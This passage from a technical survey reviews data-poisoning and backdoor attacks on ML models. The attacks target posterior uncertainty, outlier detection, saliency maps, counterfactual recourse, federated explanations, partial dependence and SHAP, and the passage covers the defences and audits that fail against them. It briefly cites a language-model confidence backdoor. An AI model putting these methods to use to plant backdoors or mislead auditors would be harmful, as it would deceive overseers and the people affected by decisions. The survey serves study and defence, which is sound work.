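Points with large positive or negative $x_i$ therefore contribute most to certainty. Deleting them widens the posterior, and repeating them narrows it because the analyst counts the same evidence twice.

The original standard deviation was 0.048. Changing 25 points doubled it, and changing 40 nearly tripled it. If the $x_i$ follow a bell curve centred on zero, the formula predicts almost exactly these increases, by a factor of about 1.9 after deleting the 25 most extreme points and about 2.8 after deleting 40.

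Reducing uncertainty was harder. The target was a standard deviation one-tenth of the original, but the attack lowered it by only about 25%. Even duplicating all 100 points would lower it by only 29%. The posterior mean also moved, although the target had the same mean as the original. The analyst would therefore be more certain of a slightly different answer, so this attack did not change uncertainty alone.

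Small changes to real data can affect both the mean and the uncertainty of an estimate. Carreau and colleagues attacked an analysis of a microcredit trial with 16,560 businesses in Mexico. Changing 20 observations moved the mean estimated effect on profits from −4.71 to 6.28 and reduced its standard deviation from 6.02 to 3.22. The original 95% interval included zero, but the new one ran from 0.02 to 12.43. Checking for repeated rows is not a reliable way to detect such an attack, because genuine data often contains duplicates and an attacker who only deletes observations adds none.

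### Targeting the variance or a decision

In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) remove the need to specify a whole target posterior. The attacker specifies only the quantities that matter, such as the mean and variance of one coefficient.

The attack's result depends heavily on how the attacker expresses the goal. One option is to aim for an unchanged mean and a higher average squared coefficient, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. In the simulation, the mean was about 2 and the variance 0.014, and the attacker wanted a variance of 0.5. Shifting the mean from 2 to 2.12 raises the average square by about as much as that extra variance would, and the mean is much easier to move. An attack with this objective therefore shifted the mean and never raised the variance. Using the squared distance from the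 original mean instead avoids this problem.

With that correction, the attack raised the variance from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, while the mean stayed within about 0.15 of its original value. The standard deviation therefore rose roughly fourfold, from 0.12 to about 0.5. A shift of up to about 0.15 in the mean is small compared with the new standard deviation but slightly larger than the original one. The attack used 100 deletions or repetitions in a dataset of 200 observations, far more than most attackers could expect to make.

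Decisions can be easier to change. Naveiro and colleagues use a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. In their example, a regulator orders work on a new home if the expected health cost exceeds the 2,000 it costs to lower the radon level. For a home in Lake County, the expected health cost was about 2,188. Deleting seven homes from the survey, all in other counties, lowered it to about 1,976 and reversed the decision.

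The deletions affect Lake County because the model shares information between counties to improve estimates where data is scarce. At the average parameter values, about 173 of the reduction in expected cost comes from a lower predicted radon level and about 46 from a narrower range of predicted levels. Narrowing the range lowers the cost because the model predicts radon on a logarithmic scale, so the very high levels in a wide range add more to the average cost than the very low levels subtract.

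The example favours the attacker, because Naveiro and colleagues chose a county where the original decision was fairly close and assumed an attacker who knows the data, the model and the regulator's costs. Even then, deleting six homes was not enough to change the decision. The result is still a useful warning that removing a small amount of data can lead an analyst to the wrong decision.

### Outlier scores

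A classifier always picks one of its known classes, even for an input that belongs to none of them. A common safeguard is to treat an input as an outlier if the model's confidence, also called the maximum-softmax score, is below a threshold. This assumes that models are less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) plant a backdoor with two sets of triggers, one that makes familiar images look like outliers to the model and another that makes outliers look familiar. The attackers control 10% of the training set and know nothing else about the victim's model. The victim trains it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

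To make familiar images look like outliers, the attackers add a faint pattern to an image and include it in the training data once with every possible label. With ten classes, the contradictory labels push the model towards a probability of 10% for each class on images with the pattern. To make outliers look familiar, they distort training images heavily to imitate outliers, add a pattern for a particular class, and label them as that class, so the model learns to predict that class confidently when the pattern is present.

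The AUC measures detection as the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random outlier, so guessing scores 50%. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the backdoored model scored 84.1% on images without signals and 2.3% on images with them, which means the detector almost always rated an outlier as more familiar than a genuine street scene when signals were present. Results were similar for photographs of public figures (97.9% and 2.7%) and brain scans (95.3% and 1.9%). Nine earlier backdoors, designed to cause wrong labels, left the AUC on Cityscapes between 44% and 60%. None of seven defences raised the new attack's AUC above 15.8%.

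This is better evidence than the language-model backdoor in *Uncertainty is Fragile* that training data alone can control confidence, because the attackers did not write the victim's loss function. But it still concerns only inputs that carry a signal, and the attackers had to mislabel many examples.

The effect on ordinary classification is less clear. Taghavi and Mirzaei wanted to preserve accuracy, but on Cityscapes it was 90.5% without signals and 79.3% with them. They give no result for a model trained on clean data, so readers cannot tell whether the backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

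The accuracy figures may also contain a mistake. Taghavi and Mirzaei list eight accuracies on clean Cityscapes images, one without a defence and seven with a defence. Seven of the eight are identical to the AUC values they report for a different experiment on CIFAR-100. Their results for the separate signals also conflict, with the signal that disguises outliers producing an AUC of 19.8% in one table and 2.5% in another. The large fall in AUC appears throughout the paper, but accuracy needs to be measured again to support the claim that classification survives.

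### Whether predictions reveal the damage

Poisoning the conformal calibration data does not change the predicted labels, so an accuracy test would miss it. A developer with trusted data can easily detect it by measuring coverage. On 1,000 correctly labelled new inputs, a fall in coverage from 90% to 85% would be clearly larger than chance variation. Coverage alone would not reveal poisoned training data, so the developer also needs to know how large the prediction sets should be.

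A widened posterior can be harder to notice, even for someone who checks the stated uncertainty of predictions. In the straight-line experiment, individual observations vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the rest of the model stays the same, doubling the uncertainty about the slope from 0.048 to 0.096 raises the total uncertainty of a prediction at $x = 1$ from about 0.502 to 0.509. Most test sets would be too noisy to reveal that increase of just over 1%, but a researcher who wants to know whether the slope is positive would see an interval for the slope that is twice as wide.

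The outlier backdoor's reported 11-point drop in accuracy would be visible on images that carry the signal, but a defender does not normally have such images. An ordinary test set also cannot measure outlier detection, even when there is no backdoor, because it contains only the known classes.

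## Explanations changed through training: saliency maps and counterfactuals

People who rely on a model may want to know why it made a prediction. A doctor, for example, may want to check that a diagnosis was based on a shadow on the lung and not on a label in the corner of the X-ray. Explanation methods are meant to show this, but an attacker may be able to change the explanation while the predictions stay the same.

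### Two kinds of saliency map

The simplest saliency map scores each value in the input by the size of the gradient. For class $c$,

$$s_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A high score means that a slight change to that value would quickly change the class's logit. These maps tend to look grainy.

Grad-CAM produces smoother maps from a late layer of an image network. That layer divides the image into a coarse grid and computes several activations for each cell, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. If $a_{ki}$ is the activation for pattern $k$ in cell $i$, and there are $m$ cells, the score of the cell is

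$$r_i = \sum_k w_k\, a_{ki}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_{kj}}$$

The weight $w_k$ is the average effect of the pattern on the class's logit. Suppose the weights for "cat" are 2 for ear-like shapes and −1 for wheel-like shapes. A cell with activations of 3 for ears and 1 for wheels scores 5, and a cell with activations of 1 for ears and 4 for wheels scores −2. Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

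### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drives the prediction. In a deletion test, researchers remove parts of the input, starting with those the explanation scores highest, and record the model's confidence. If the explanation is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the parts back in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used both tests on handwritten digits. With its method, confidence averaged about 15% during deletion and 96% during insertion. Neither test is conclusive, because a partly blank image is unlike the training data and the model may behave oddly on it.

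A suspicious explanation may be false, or it may accurately describe a model that has changed. If poisoned X-rays train a model to diagnose pneumonia from a hospital's printed marker, a saliency map that highlights the marker is accurate and gives the doctor good reason to distrust the model. If an attacker instead trains the model so that it still relies on the lung but its map highlights the marker, the map is false. Covering the marker should distinguish the two cases, because it changes the prediction only in the first.

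The distinction is less clear for gradient maps, because the method computes the slopes correctly even when someone has manipulated the model. The map misleads people who take a steep slope to mean that a feature strongly affects predictions on real inputs, where the feature may never vary independently of the others.

### Steering the slopes

An ordinary loss contains no term for the slopes, so training can leave some of them almost arbitrary, as with two features that are always equal. An attacker who controls training can use this freedom, much as Anders and colleagues did, by adding a second term to the loss:

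$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

Here $h(x;\theta)$ is the explanation, $r_x$ is the explanation the attacker wants for input $x$, and $d$ measures how much they differ. The first term keeps the label correct, and the second changes the function around $x$ until the explanation matches $r_x$. They conflict only to the extent that $r_x$ requires slopes that the data rule out.

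In an explanation backdoor, $r_x$ is whatever explanation the attacker wants people to see if the input carries the attacker's signal, and the original model's explanation otherwise.

### Explanation backdoors

Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, built backdoors that change a network's saliency maps but not its labels. One version moves the highlighted area to the edge of the image, which rarely contains anything relevant. The other lowers the scores of the highest-ranked pixels in the original map, without specifying what the map should highlight instead.

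They tested both versions against gradient maps, Grad-CAM and VisualBackProp, a method that traces activations from the last layers back to the image without gradients. The table shows results for two networks that identify 200 species of birds. Before the attack, VGG19 correctly classified 80.6% of ordinary test images and ResNet50 81.7%. "Maps changed" is the share of images with the signal whose map came close enough to the attacker's goal.

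| Method and goal | VGG19: accuracy on ordinary images | VGG19: maps changed | ResNet50: accuracy on ordinary images | ResNet50: maps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, towards the edge | 79.9% | 99.5% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Grad-CAM, away from the top pixels | 79.2% | 98.1% | 82.1% | 99.7% |
| Gradient, towards the edge | 73.3% | 79.1% | 77.7% | 43.5% |
| Gradient, away from the top pixels | 76.4% | 59.6% | 77.1% | 47.1% |
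| VisualBackProp, towards the edge | 74.4% | 99.7% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| VisualBackProp, away from the top pixels | 78.0% | 96.4% | 81.6% | 77.3% |

Only five of the twelve attacked networks, four of them ResNet50s, stayed within one point of their original accuracy. Attacks on gradient maps lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points and also changed fewer maps. That comparison is rough because Fang and Choromanska set a separate success threshold for each network and method.

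A third network detected 14 diseases in chest X-rays. Its AUC for separating images with a disease from those without it averaged 83.7% before the attacks and between 82.2% and 83.7% after them. The attacks changed 63% to 99% of the maps.

Fang and Choromanska also trained networks to do the reverse, giving misleading maps on ordinary images and correct ones only on images with the signal. They propose this as a way to restrict explanations to authorised users, but it also shows how much control a trainer has over the maps. One ResNet50 network had misleading VisualBackProp maps for 90.7% of ordinary images, and its accuracy was 81.1%, 0.6 points below the original.

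In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) tested similar attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that was originally 91.9% accurate. They produced the maps with gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that passes relevance scores backwards through the network one layer at a time. In the simplest attack, the signal makes a square appear in the map without changing the label. The errors in the table are mean squared differences between maps, so lower values mean closer matches.

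| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Difference from the original map | Accuracy, images with the signal | Difference from the intended map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91.7% | 0.603 | 81.6% | 0.120 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.5% | 0.097 | 89.3% | 0.043 |
| Layer-by-layer relevance | 91.3% | 0.114 | 88.9% | 0.057 |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.6 points, or by at most 1.0 when the researchers optimised a different measure of similarity. Gradient maps of ordinary images changed much more than the other two kinds of map, so someone who had kept the original maps might notice the tampering. Accuracy also fell on images with the signal, by 10 points in the attack on gradient maps. Part of that drop may come from the signal itself, because in Fang and Choromanska's tests, adding it lowered even the clean VGG19 network's accuracy from 80.6% to 76.1%.

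Noppel and colleagues then combined the false map with an ordinary backdoor. The signal produced the attacker's label on at least 99.6% of images, together with a map chosen to distract an analyst. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 91.0% and 92.0%. The networks reproduced a fixed, meaningless pattern almost exactly, with a difference of at most 0.09. They were much worse at producing the opposite of each image's original map (a difference above 1), perhaps because this requires a different map for every image. Another version changes the label but keeps the original map, so the explanation contains no sign of the attack.

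In both studies the attacker controls training. Fang and Choromanska describe their method as poisoning a dataset, because they pair images that carry the signal with false maps. But those maps affect the network only through the added loss term, and the victim in their scenario downloads a finished network.

Data alone could still influence the slopes. If two features are almost always equal, a few training examples in which they differ can determine how the model divides the weight between them. Neither study tests whether an attacker could use such examples to make an honest victim's model produce a saliency map of the attacker's choice.

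### Counterfactual explanations and the cost of recourse

There is better evidence that poisoned data alone can change counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had 10,000 less debt". When the original decision was unfavourable, researchers call this recourse. For an input $x$ and a desired outcome $y'$, the method looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

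$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y'\big) + C\,\mathcal{C}(\delta)$$

where $h$ is now the classifier. The first term penalises changes that fail to produce the desired outcome. The second is the cost of making the change, weighted by $C$. The cost of recourse is $\mathcal{C}(\delta)$ for the best change found. A common choice is to add up the absolute changes in all the features, although the real difficulty of a change depends on the person.

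Suppose a lender considers only an applicant's income minus debt, in thousands, and gives each applicant the same decision as the most similar one in its records. The records contain a rejected applicant at 20 and an approved one at 40, so the approval threshold is halfway between them, at 30. Someone at 20 has to improve by 10 to be approved. If an attacker adds a rejected applicant at 30, the threshold moves to 35, halfway between 30 and 40, and the improvement needed for recourse rises from 10 to 15.

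The new explanation is faithful, since a person who pays off 15,000 of debt will get the loan. The attack changed the model, but the explanation still describes that model accurately, so a deletion test or any other check of faithfulness would not reveal a problem.

The effect on the lender's accuracy depends only on applicants between 30 and 35, whom the model used to approve and now rejects. If they make up 4% of applicants and all of them would have repaid, accuracy drops by 4 points. If half of them would have defaulted, accuracy doesn't change. In both cases, everyone the lender had already rejected now has to improve by 5 more.

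### Raising the cost with added data

*The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies data poisoning in the strict sense, where attackers only add labelled examples to the training data. The attacker can query the model and compute counterfactuals for it, but doesn't need access to the model's internals.

A local attack increases how much one person must change to get the favourable decision. A group attack does this for one part of the population, such as one sex, and a global attack does it for everyone who gets the unfavourable decision. In each case, the attacker adds examples with the unfavourable label near the decision boundary, which pushes the boundary away from the targeted people. Ideally, the attack would preserve predictive performance and not affect how much other people must change, but the method enforces neither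 condition. It relies on the classifier being flexible enough to change only near the added examples.

Artelt and colleagues prove that the local attack works against a nearest-neighbour classifier like the lender's. It works because adding a rejected example can turn approvals into rejections but never the reverse, so recourse gets no easier for any rejected person. If the attacker places the example exactly at the target's easiest counterfactual, that option no longer leads to approval, and every remaining option is harder.

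A second theorem covers global attacks on a linear support vector machine, which puts its boundary in the middle of the widest gap between two classes. If a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, filling the unfavourable side of the gap with unfavourable examples means that everyone on that side needs a larger change to get a favourable decision. In the loan example, filling the range from 20 to 30 with rejected records would move the threshold to 35. Artelt and colleagues expect that a small subset of these examples would usually be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. With several features, a few added examples could tilt the boundary and bring it closer to some people.

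An earlier version of *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) also shows why it is hard to target one person without affecting similar people. Suppose two applicants are a distance of 2 apart, and poisoning raises the first applicant's cost of recourse from 10 to 15. The second applicant's cost must now be at least 13. Otherwise, the first could make the changes needed to match the second, at a cost of 2, then follow the second's recourse for a total cost below 15. By this reasoning, a neighbour's cost must rise whenever the target's cost rises by more than twice the distance between them.

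The experiments attacked a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network, using records of 1,000 loan applicants, 442 diabetes patients and 1,994 US communities. Artelt and colleagues computed recourse with four methods. One picks the nearest training example with the desired outcome. DiCE offers several different small changes. FACE and counterfactuals guided by prototypes favour changes that lead to realistic cases.

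The table shows the median increase in cost under the global attack. Each range covers the three types of model, and the amount of poison is roughly what each method needed before the increase became significant.

| Recourse method | Poison added | Loans | Diabetes | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | 10% | 1.06 to 4.94 | 0.64 to 2.28 | 4.32 to 9.81 |
| DiCE | 10% | 1.93 to 7.59 | 0.66 to 2.23 | 6.65 to 9.45 |
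| Prototypes | 20% | 0.38 to 8.33 | 1.24 to 2.46 | 9.04 to 14.22 |
| FACE | 40% | −0.91 to 2.36 | −0.24 to 1.60 | 11.17 to 15.24 |

These are absolute changes, so they can be compared within a dataset but not between datasets. The attack raised the cost in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three failures were with FACE. Artelt and colleagues suggest that requiring realistic counterfactuals may make recourse more stable. For the loan data, 10% poison means 80 to 90 added records, which an outsider could plausibly supply. Reaching 40% would be much harder.

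Group attacks generally needed more poison and had smaller effects. With 40% poison and DiCE, the gap in cost between men and women applying for loans grew by only 0.08 to 0.47, while the gap between the two groups in the communities data grew by 7.0 to 10.1. Group attacks were probably weaker because the groups overlap, so raising one person's cost also affects similar people in the other group. The researchers tested the local attack only on the diabetes data with a neural network, where it raised the cost for the people it targeted.

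Predictive performance generally fell as the attackers added more poison, and it fell most in the global attack, which has to move the decision boundary for everyone. The study is good evidence that poisoned data alone can make recourse harder, but weaker evidence that it can do so while keeping accuracy within a one-point tolerance. Two standard outlier detectors found a smaller share of the added examples than random guessing at the true poisoning rate would have.

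An attacker who controls the training loss can manipulate explanations more selectively. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes models that look fair to an auditor but offer certain groups much easier recourse when the input is changed slightly.

### False summaries in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains the model on its own records and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them. Wasif and colleagues propose xFedAlign, a system in which participants also send a summary of the parts of the input that matter most for each class. The server combines the summaries into a shared explanation, and participants adjust their own explanations towards it.

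Participants compute these explanations from a small surrogate, a second model that imitates the main one. The adjustment affects only the surrogate, so a false summary can distort the explanations without changing any of the main model's labels. Wasif and colleagues call this attribution poisoning and write the attacker's problem as

$$\max \;\; \lambda_1\, \Delta\mathrm{Top} + \lambda_2\, \Delta\mathrm{Drift} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta\mathrm{Acc} \leq \delta$$

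$\Delta\mathrm{Top}$ is the share of the highest-ranked parts that the attack replaces, $\Delta\mathrm{Drift}$ is the increase in disagreement between the participants' explanations and the shared one, and $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy lost. Unlike most of the attacks on robustness, this one explicitly limits lost accuracy. In the experiments, malicious participants exaggerated the importance of a fixed part of the input while keeping their own loss on the classification task within a tolerance.

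xFedAlign defends against this by limiting the size of each summary, adding a little noise, and taking the median score for each part of the input instead of the average. Suppose that five honest participants report scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for a pixel, and three malicious ones report 100. The average is 39.4, but the median is 4.5. The honest participants alone would have had a median of 3, so the attack still has some effect.

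The table shows how many of the 128 highest-ranked pixels the attack replaced on MNIST. The other methods include ordinary federated learning with explanations computed afterwards.

| Share of malicious participants | Other methods | xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 49 | 2 |
| 30% | 49 | 27 |
| 40% | 49 | 49 |

The defence works well at 20% and partly at 30%. At 40%, it no longer protects the ranking, even though most participants are still honest. It still reduces the drift, which rose by 0.009, compared with 0.011 to 0.016 for the other methods. Every method eventually loses exactly 49 pixels, which suggests that the attack's design sets this limit.

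xFedAlign matched the 98.6% accuracy of ordinary federated learning on MNIST when there was no attack and participants had similar data. The robustness results cover only the explanations, so they don't show how much the attack reduced accuracy. They also come from one simple dataset and, in the standard setup, only eight participants.

### Explanations as evidence

If an outsider supplied the model, a sensible saliency map is weak evidence that the model is sound. Noppel and colleagues showed that a backdoor can change the predicted label while keeping the original map, which undermines proposals to detect backdoors by looking for strange explanations. A strange map is a better reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the wrong feature or only has misleading gradients. In Fang and Choromanska's example, an attack makes sex appear to be the most important feature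 in a model that predicts credit card defaults. An auditor could test this by changing the recorded sex and checking whether the prediction changes.

An auditor might also compare several explanation methods, since an attack that fools one may not fool the rest. However, Fang and Choromanska tested an attack on all three of their methods at once, and it changed all three kinds of map, with accuracy similar to that of the separate attacks. The attacker has to include each method in the loss, so an auditor may do better with a method that the attacker didn't anticipate. Even then, the comparison can be hard to interpret. Noppel and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and their layer-by-layer method produce similar maps partly because both enlarge scores from the end of the network, so their agreement adds little evidence. Gradient maps look different from both even in a model that hasn't been attacked.

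Retraining is a stronger check on an explanation backdoor. If the victim trains a new model on trusted data with an ordinary loss, that loss doesn't reward the false maps, so the new model's explanations should differ from the delivered model's wherever the attacker changed them. But a different random seed can also change which features a model relies on, so the victim would need to retrain several models to know how much difference is normal. This is expensive, and many victims download a model because they can't afford to train one.

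Comparing recourse methods or retraining the model is not enough by itself to detect poisoned counterfactuals. Different methods can all recommend larger changes, because they all measure the distance to the same displaced decision boundary. Retraining on the same data reproduces that boundary. To detect the poisoning, the developer needs to train a second model on data that the attacker could not alter, and compare how much the same people would have to change under each model.

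## Explanations changed through background data: partial dependence, SHAP and fairwashing

Attacks on saliency maps and counterfactuals change the model. Some other explanation methods also depend on background data, a sample over which they average the model's outputs. Anyone who controls this sample can change the explanation without changing the model.

The attack does not change the model, so accuracy stays the same. Its success depends on how much the attacker can change the explanation and whether an auditor would notice that the background sample is unusual.

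### Two ways of averaging

Partial dependence shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To find its value at age 60, an analyst sets the age of everyone in the background data to 60, leaves their other features alone and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve. For a model $f$, a feature $c$ and background rows $z_1, \dots, z_N$,

$$\mathrm{PD}_c(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(z_i^{\,c=v}\big)$$

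where $z_i^{\,c=v}$ is row $i$ with feature $c$ set to $v$.

SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) explains a single prediction. It compares the input $x$ with a background row $z$ and divides the difference between their outputs among the features. Starting from $z$, it switches the features one at a time to their values in $x$ and records how much the output changes at each step. The size of each step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

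$$\phi_c(x, z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\big[f(z^{\,S \cup \{c\} \to x}) - f(z^{\,S \to x})\big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that come before $c$ in the order, and $z^{\,S \to x}$ is the background row with those features set to their values in $x$. The final score for feature $c$ is the average of $\phi_c(x, z_i)$ over the background rows. The scores always add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average background output.

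A small example shows how much the background data affects these explanations. Let the model be $f(a, b) = ab$, and let $a$ be 0 in each of four background rows. The table shows the partial dependence of the output on $a$ and the SHAP scores for the input $a = 2$, $b = 1$, where the output is 2.

| Values of $b$ in the background | Slope of the curve for $a$ | SHAP score of $a$ | SHAP score of $b$ |
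|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Changing two of the four rows makes the curve flat, as if $a$ had no effect, and moves half of the SHAP score from $a$ to $b$. The model still computes $ab$ for every input. Its outputs on the background rows also stay the same, because $a$ is 0 in all of them, so comparing those outputs before and after would not reveal the change.

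All the explanations in the table are calculated correctly. In the second row, raising $a$ increases the output for half of the background rows and lowers it for the other half, so a flat line is the right average. The line misleads people only if the background doesn't represent the cases they care about, for example if $b$ is really always 1.

If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, an attacker who changes the background data can raise or lower a partial dependence curve but can't change its shape. Changing the shape requires an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as in the product $ab$. SHAP scores can change even without interactions. In a linear model with weight $w$ on a feature, the feature's SHAP score is $w$ times the difference between its value in the input and its average in the background data. Shifting that average to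 match the input's value makes the score zero.

### Bending a partial dependence curve

In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) consider a developer who gives an auditor an altered dataset for examining a model. The auditor doesn't have the original data. The developer may change any feature except the one that the partial dependence curve describes.

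The researchers test a targeted attack and a robustness check. In the targeted attack, they search for data that brings the curve as close as possible to one the attacker has chosen, such as a falling line instead of a rising one. In the robustness check, they search for data that moves the curve as far as possible from the original. They measure distance in both tests as the average squared difference between two curves. They usually subtract each curve's average first, because otherwise the search tends to shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

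They also use two search methods. The first, a genetic algorithm, keeps a collection of candidate datasets, combines them, adds small random changes and retains the best ones. It only needs the model's outputs, so it works with any type of model. The second follows the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the data. It is more efficient, but it requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, such as a neural network.

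One of the two datasets is synthetic, with a numerical target calculated by a known formula. The other contains medical records with 13 features for predicting heart attacks. On both, the gradient method could make the curves of neural networks rise or fall as the attacker wished, and larger networks were generally easier to manipulate.

The genetic algorithm allowed a comparison between model types. The table shows the robustness check results for the heart data, averaged over six runs. The square root in the last column gives a typical gap between the original and altered curves.

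| Model | Average squared change (millionths) | Typical gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 2 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 77 | 0.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 133 | 1.2 |
| Support vector machine | 451 | 2.1 |
| Neural network | 501 | 2.2 |
| Decision tree | 798 | 2.8 |

The attack had almost no effect on the linear model, as expected from the argument about interactions. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, were also robust. Increasing the number of trees from 10 to 320 reduced the squared change for random forests from 62 to 13 millionths, but raised it from 1 to 321 millionths for gradient boosting, which builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Irrelevant features also helped the attacker. Adding eight columns of random noise before training raised the squared change for one neural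 network from 41 to 227.

Even the largest typical gap in the table is under three percentage points, which would rarely change anyone's view of a model. The worked examples are more worrying. For a support vector machine, one altered dataset made the predicted risk appear to rise with age, and another made it appear to fall. A third gave an average prediction of about 0.5 regardless of the patient's sex, which hid the model's reliance on sex. A fourth gave about 0.7, making the model look biased, so an attacker can also use altered data to discredit a model.

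Baniecki and colleagues describe the changes to the data as moderate. They report average Jensen–Shannon distances of 0.021 to 0.027 across the features, where zero means two distributions are the same. But the attacks left most features unchanged, and in the examples with age, only two of the 13 differed. If the average covers all 13, those two moved by an average of about 0.14 to 0.18, which would be easier to spot in a check of individual features.

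### How far a curve can move

A later paper gives a limit on the damage. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove that if the model's output always lies between $-B$ and $B$, then at every point of the curve

$$\big|\mathrm{PD}_c(v) - \mathrm{PD}'_c(v)\big| \leq 2B \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the original and altered distributions of the other features. It equals the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. In the example with $ab$, the attacker replaced half the rows, so $d_{\mathrm{TV}} = 0.5$. At $a = 1$ the outputs are 1 or −1, so $B = 1$ and the limit is 1. The curve really does fall by that much, from 1 to 0.

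For a model that outputs probabilities, subtracting 0.5 from every output lowers $B$ to 0.5, and the limit becomes $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. An attacker who replaces 10% of the background rows can therefore move the curve by at most 10 percentage points at any value. The limit gives little protection if the attacker slightly changes every row, because $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ could then be large even though each feature looks nearly the same.

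The same paper reports attacks on neural networks trained on three datasets. The attack could usually change the curve drastically on a dataset of 768 patients, used to predict who has diabetes, but it often had little effect on a synthetic dataset. Partial dependence was more robust on average than conditional dependence, which uses only the background rows whose own value of the feature is close to $v$. One likely reason is that each conditional average uses fewer rows, so each altered row counts for more.

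### Hiding a sensitive feature from SHAP

The attacks on partial dependence use altered records, which may look odd on inspection. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows that a company can also mislead an auditor with genuine records by choosing which ones to hand over.

In their scenario, an auditor already knows that a model gives one group better results on average. The company replies that the model doesn't use group membership directly and that the difference comes from acceptable features, such as qualifications. The auditor uses SHAP to check. With members of one group as the inputs and members of the other as the background, the average scores add up to the gap between the groups:

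$$\sum_c \Phi_c = \mathbb{E}_{\text{group 0}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{group 1}}[f(x)]$$

A large score for the sensitive feature suggests that the model relies on it directly. For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor only a sample of full records from each group, along with the model's outputs for everyone.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, with samples of 200 records. The table shows the median reduction in the size of the sensitive feature's score.

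| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Model accuracy | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 68–69% | About 90% |
| Marketing (bank customers) | Age | 91% | About 90% |
| Adult (income) | Gender | 86–87% | About 50% |
| Communities (crime rates) | Share of white residents | 82–83% | About 50% |

In one attack on an income model, gender went from having the most negative SHAP score to having the sixth most negative. If the background sample keeps the average outputs of both groups nearly the same, the scores must still add up to nearly the same gap, so the influence removed from gender has to reappear under other features. Suppose the model's output is 20 points lower for women than for men on average, and SHAP attributes 10 of those points to gender. Halving that attribution moves 5 points to features such as occupation, which may seem a more acceptable reason for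 the gap.

The attack can succeed only because the models use the sensitive feature differently for different people. Everyone in the background data has the same value of that feature, so if a model added a fixed amount for it, the feature's score would be the same whichever records were chosen. Because the effect varies, a biased sample can favour people for whom the feature matters little.

To detect a biased sample, the simulated auditor ran two statistical tests on the model's outputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, and the Wald test compares averages. Running both on each group made four tests, so the auditor divided the 5% significance level by four, a Bonferroni correction that limits false alarms. The auditor wrongly flagged 3.8% to 5.0% of genuinely random samples and consistently failed to detect the attacks.

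This is weaker evidence of undetectability than it may sound. The attackers knew the tests and chose samples that would usually pass them. The tests also use only the outputs, which, as with $ab$, can stay the same while the features behind them change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the company's sample with another random sample of 200, although the auditor has the outputs for everyone. By the standard formula, it detects a difference only if the share of outputs below some value differs by about 16 percentage points. Comparing the sample with the full set of outputs would lower this threshold to about 11 points if the full set is large.

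An earlier attack on SHAP used a genetic algorithm to alter the records instead of selecting them. In tests by Laberge and colleagues, the auditor quickly detected the attack on the marketing and communities data. The attack was harder to detect on the income data, but it reduced the score for gender by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours.

Biased selection also has limits. In the main experiments, the researchers hid one feature at a time. In preliminary tests on the income data, they tried to hide gender together with relationship and marital status, which can reveal gender. They considerably reduced two of the three scores, but the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. The attack also applies only to versions of SHAP that mix feature values from different people regardless of whether the combination is plausible, though most methods in the popular SHAP software do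 this.

### Fairwashing with a substitute model

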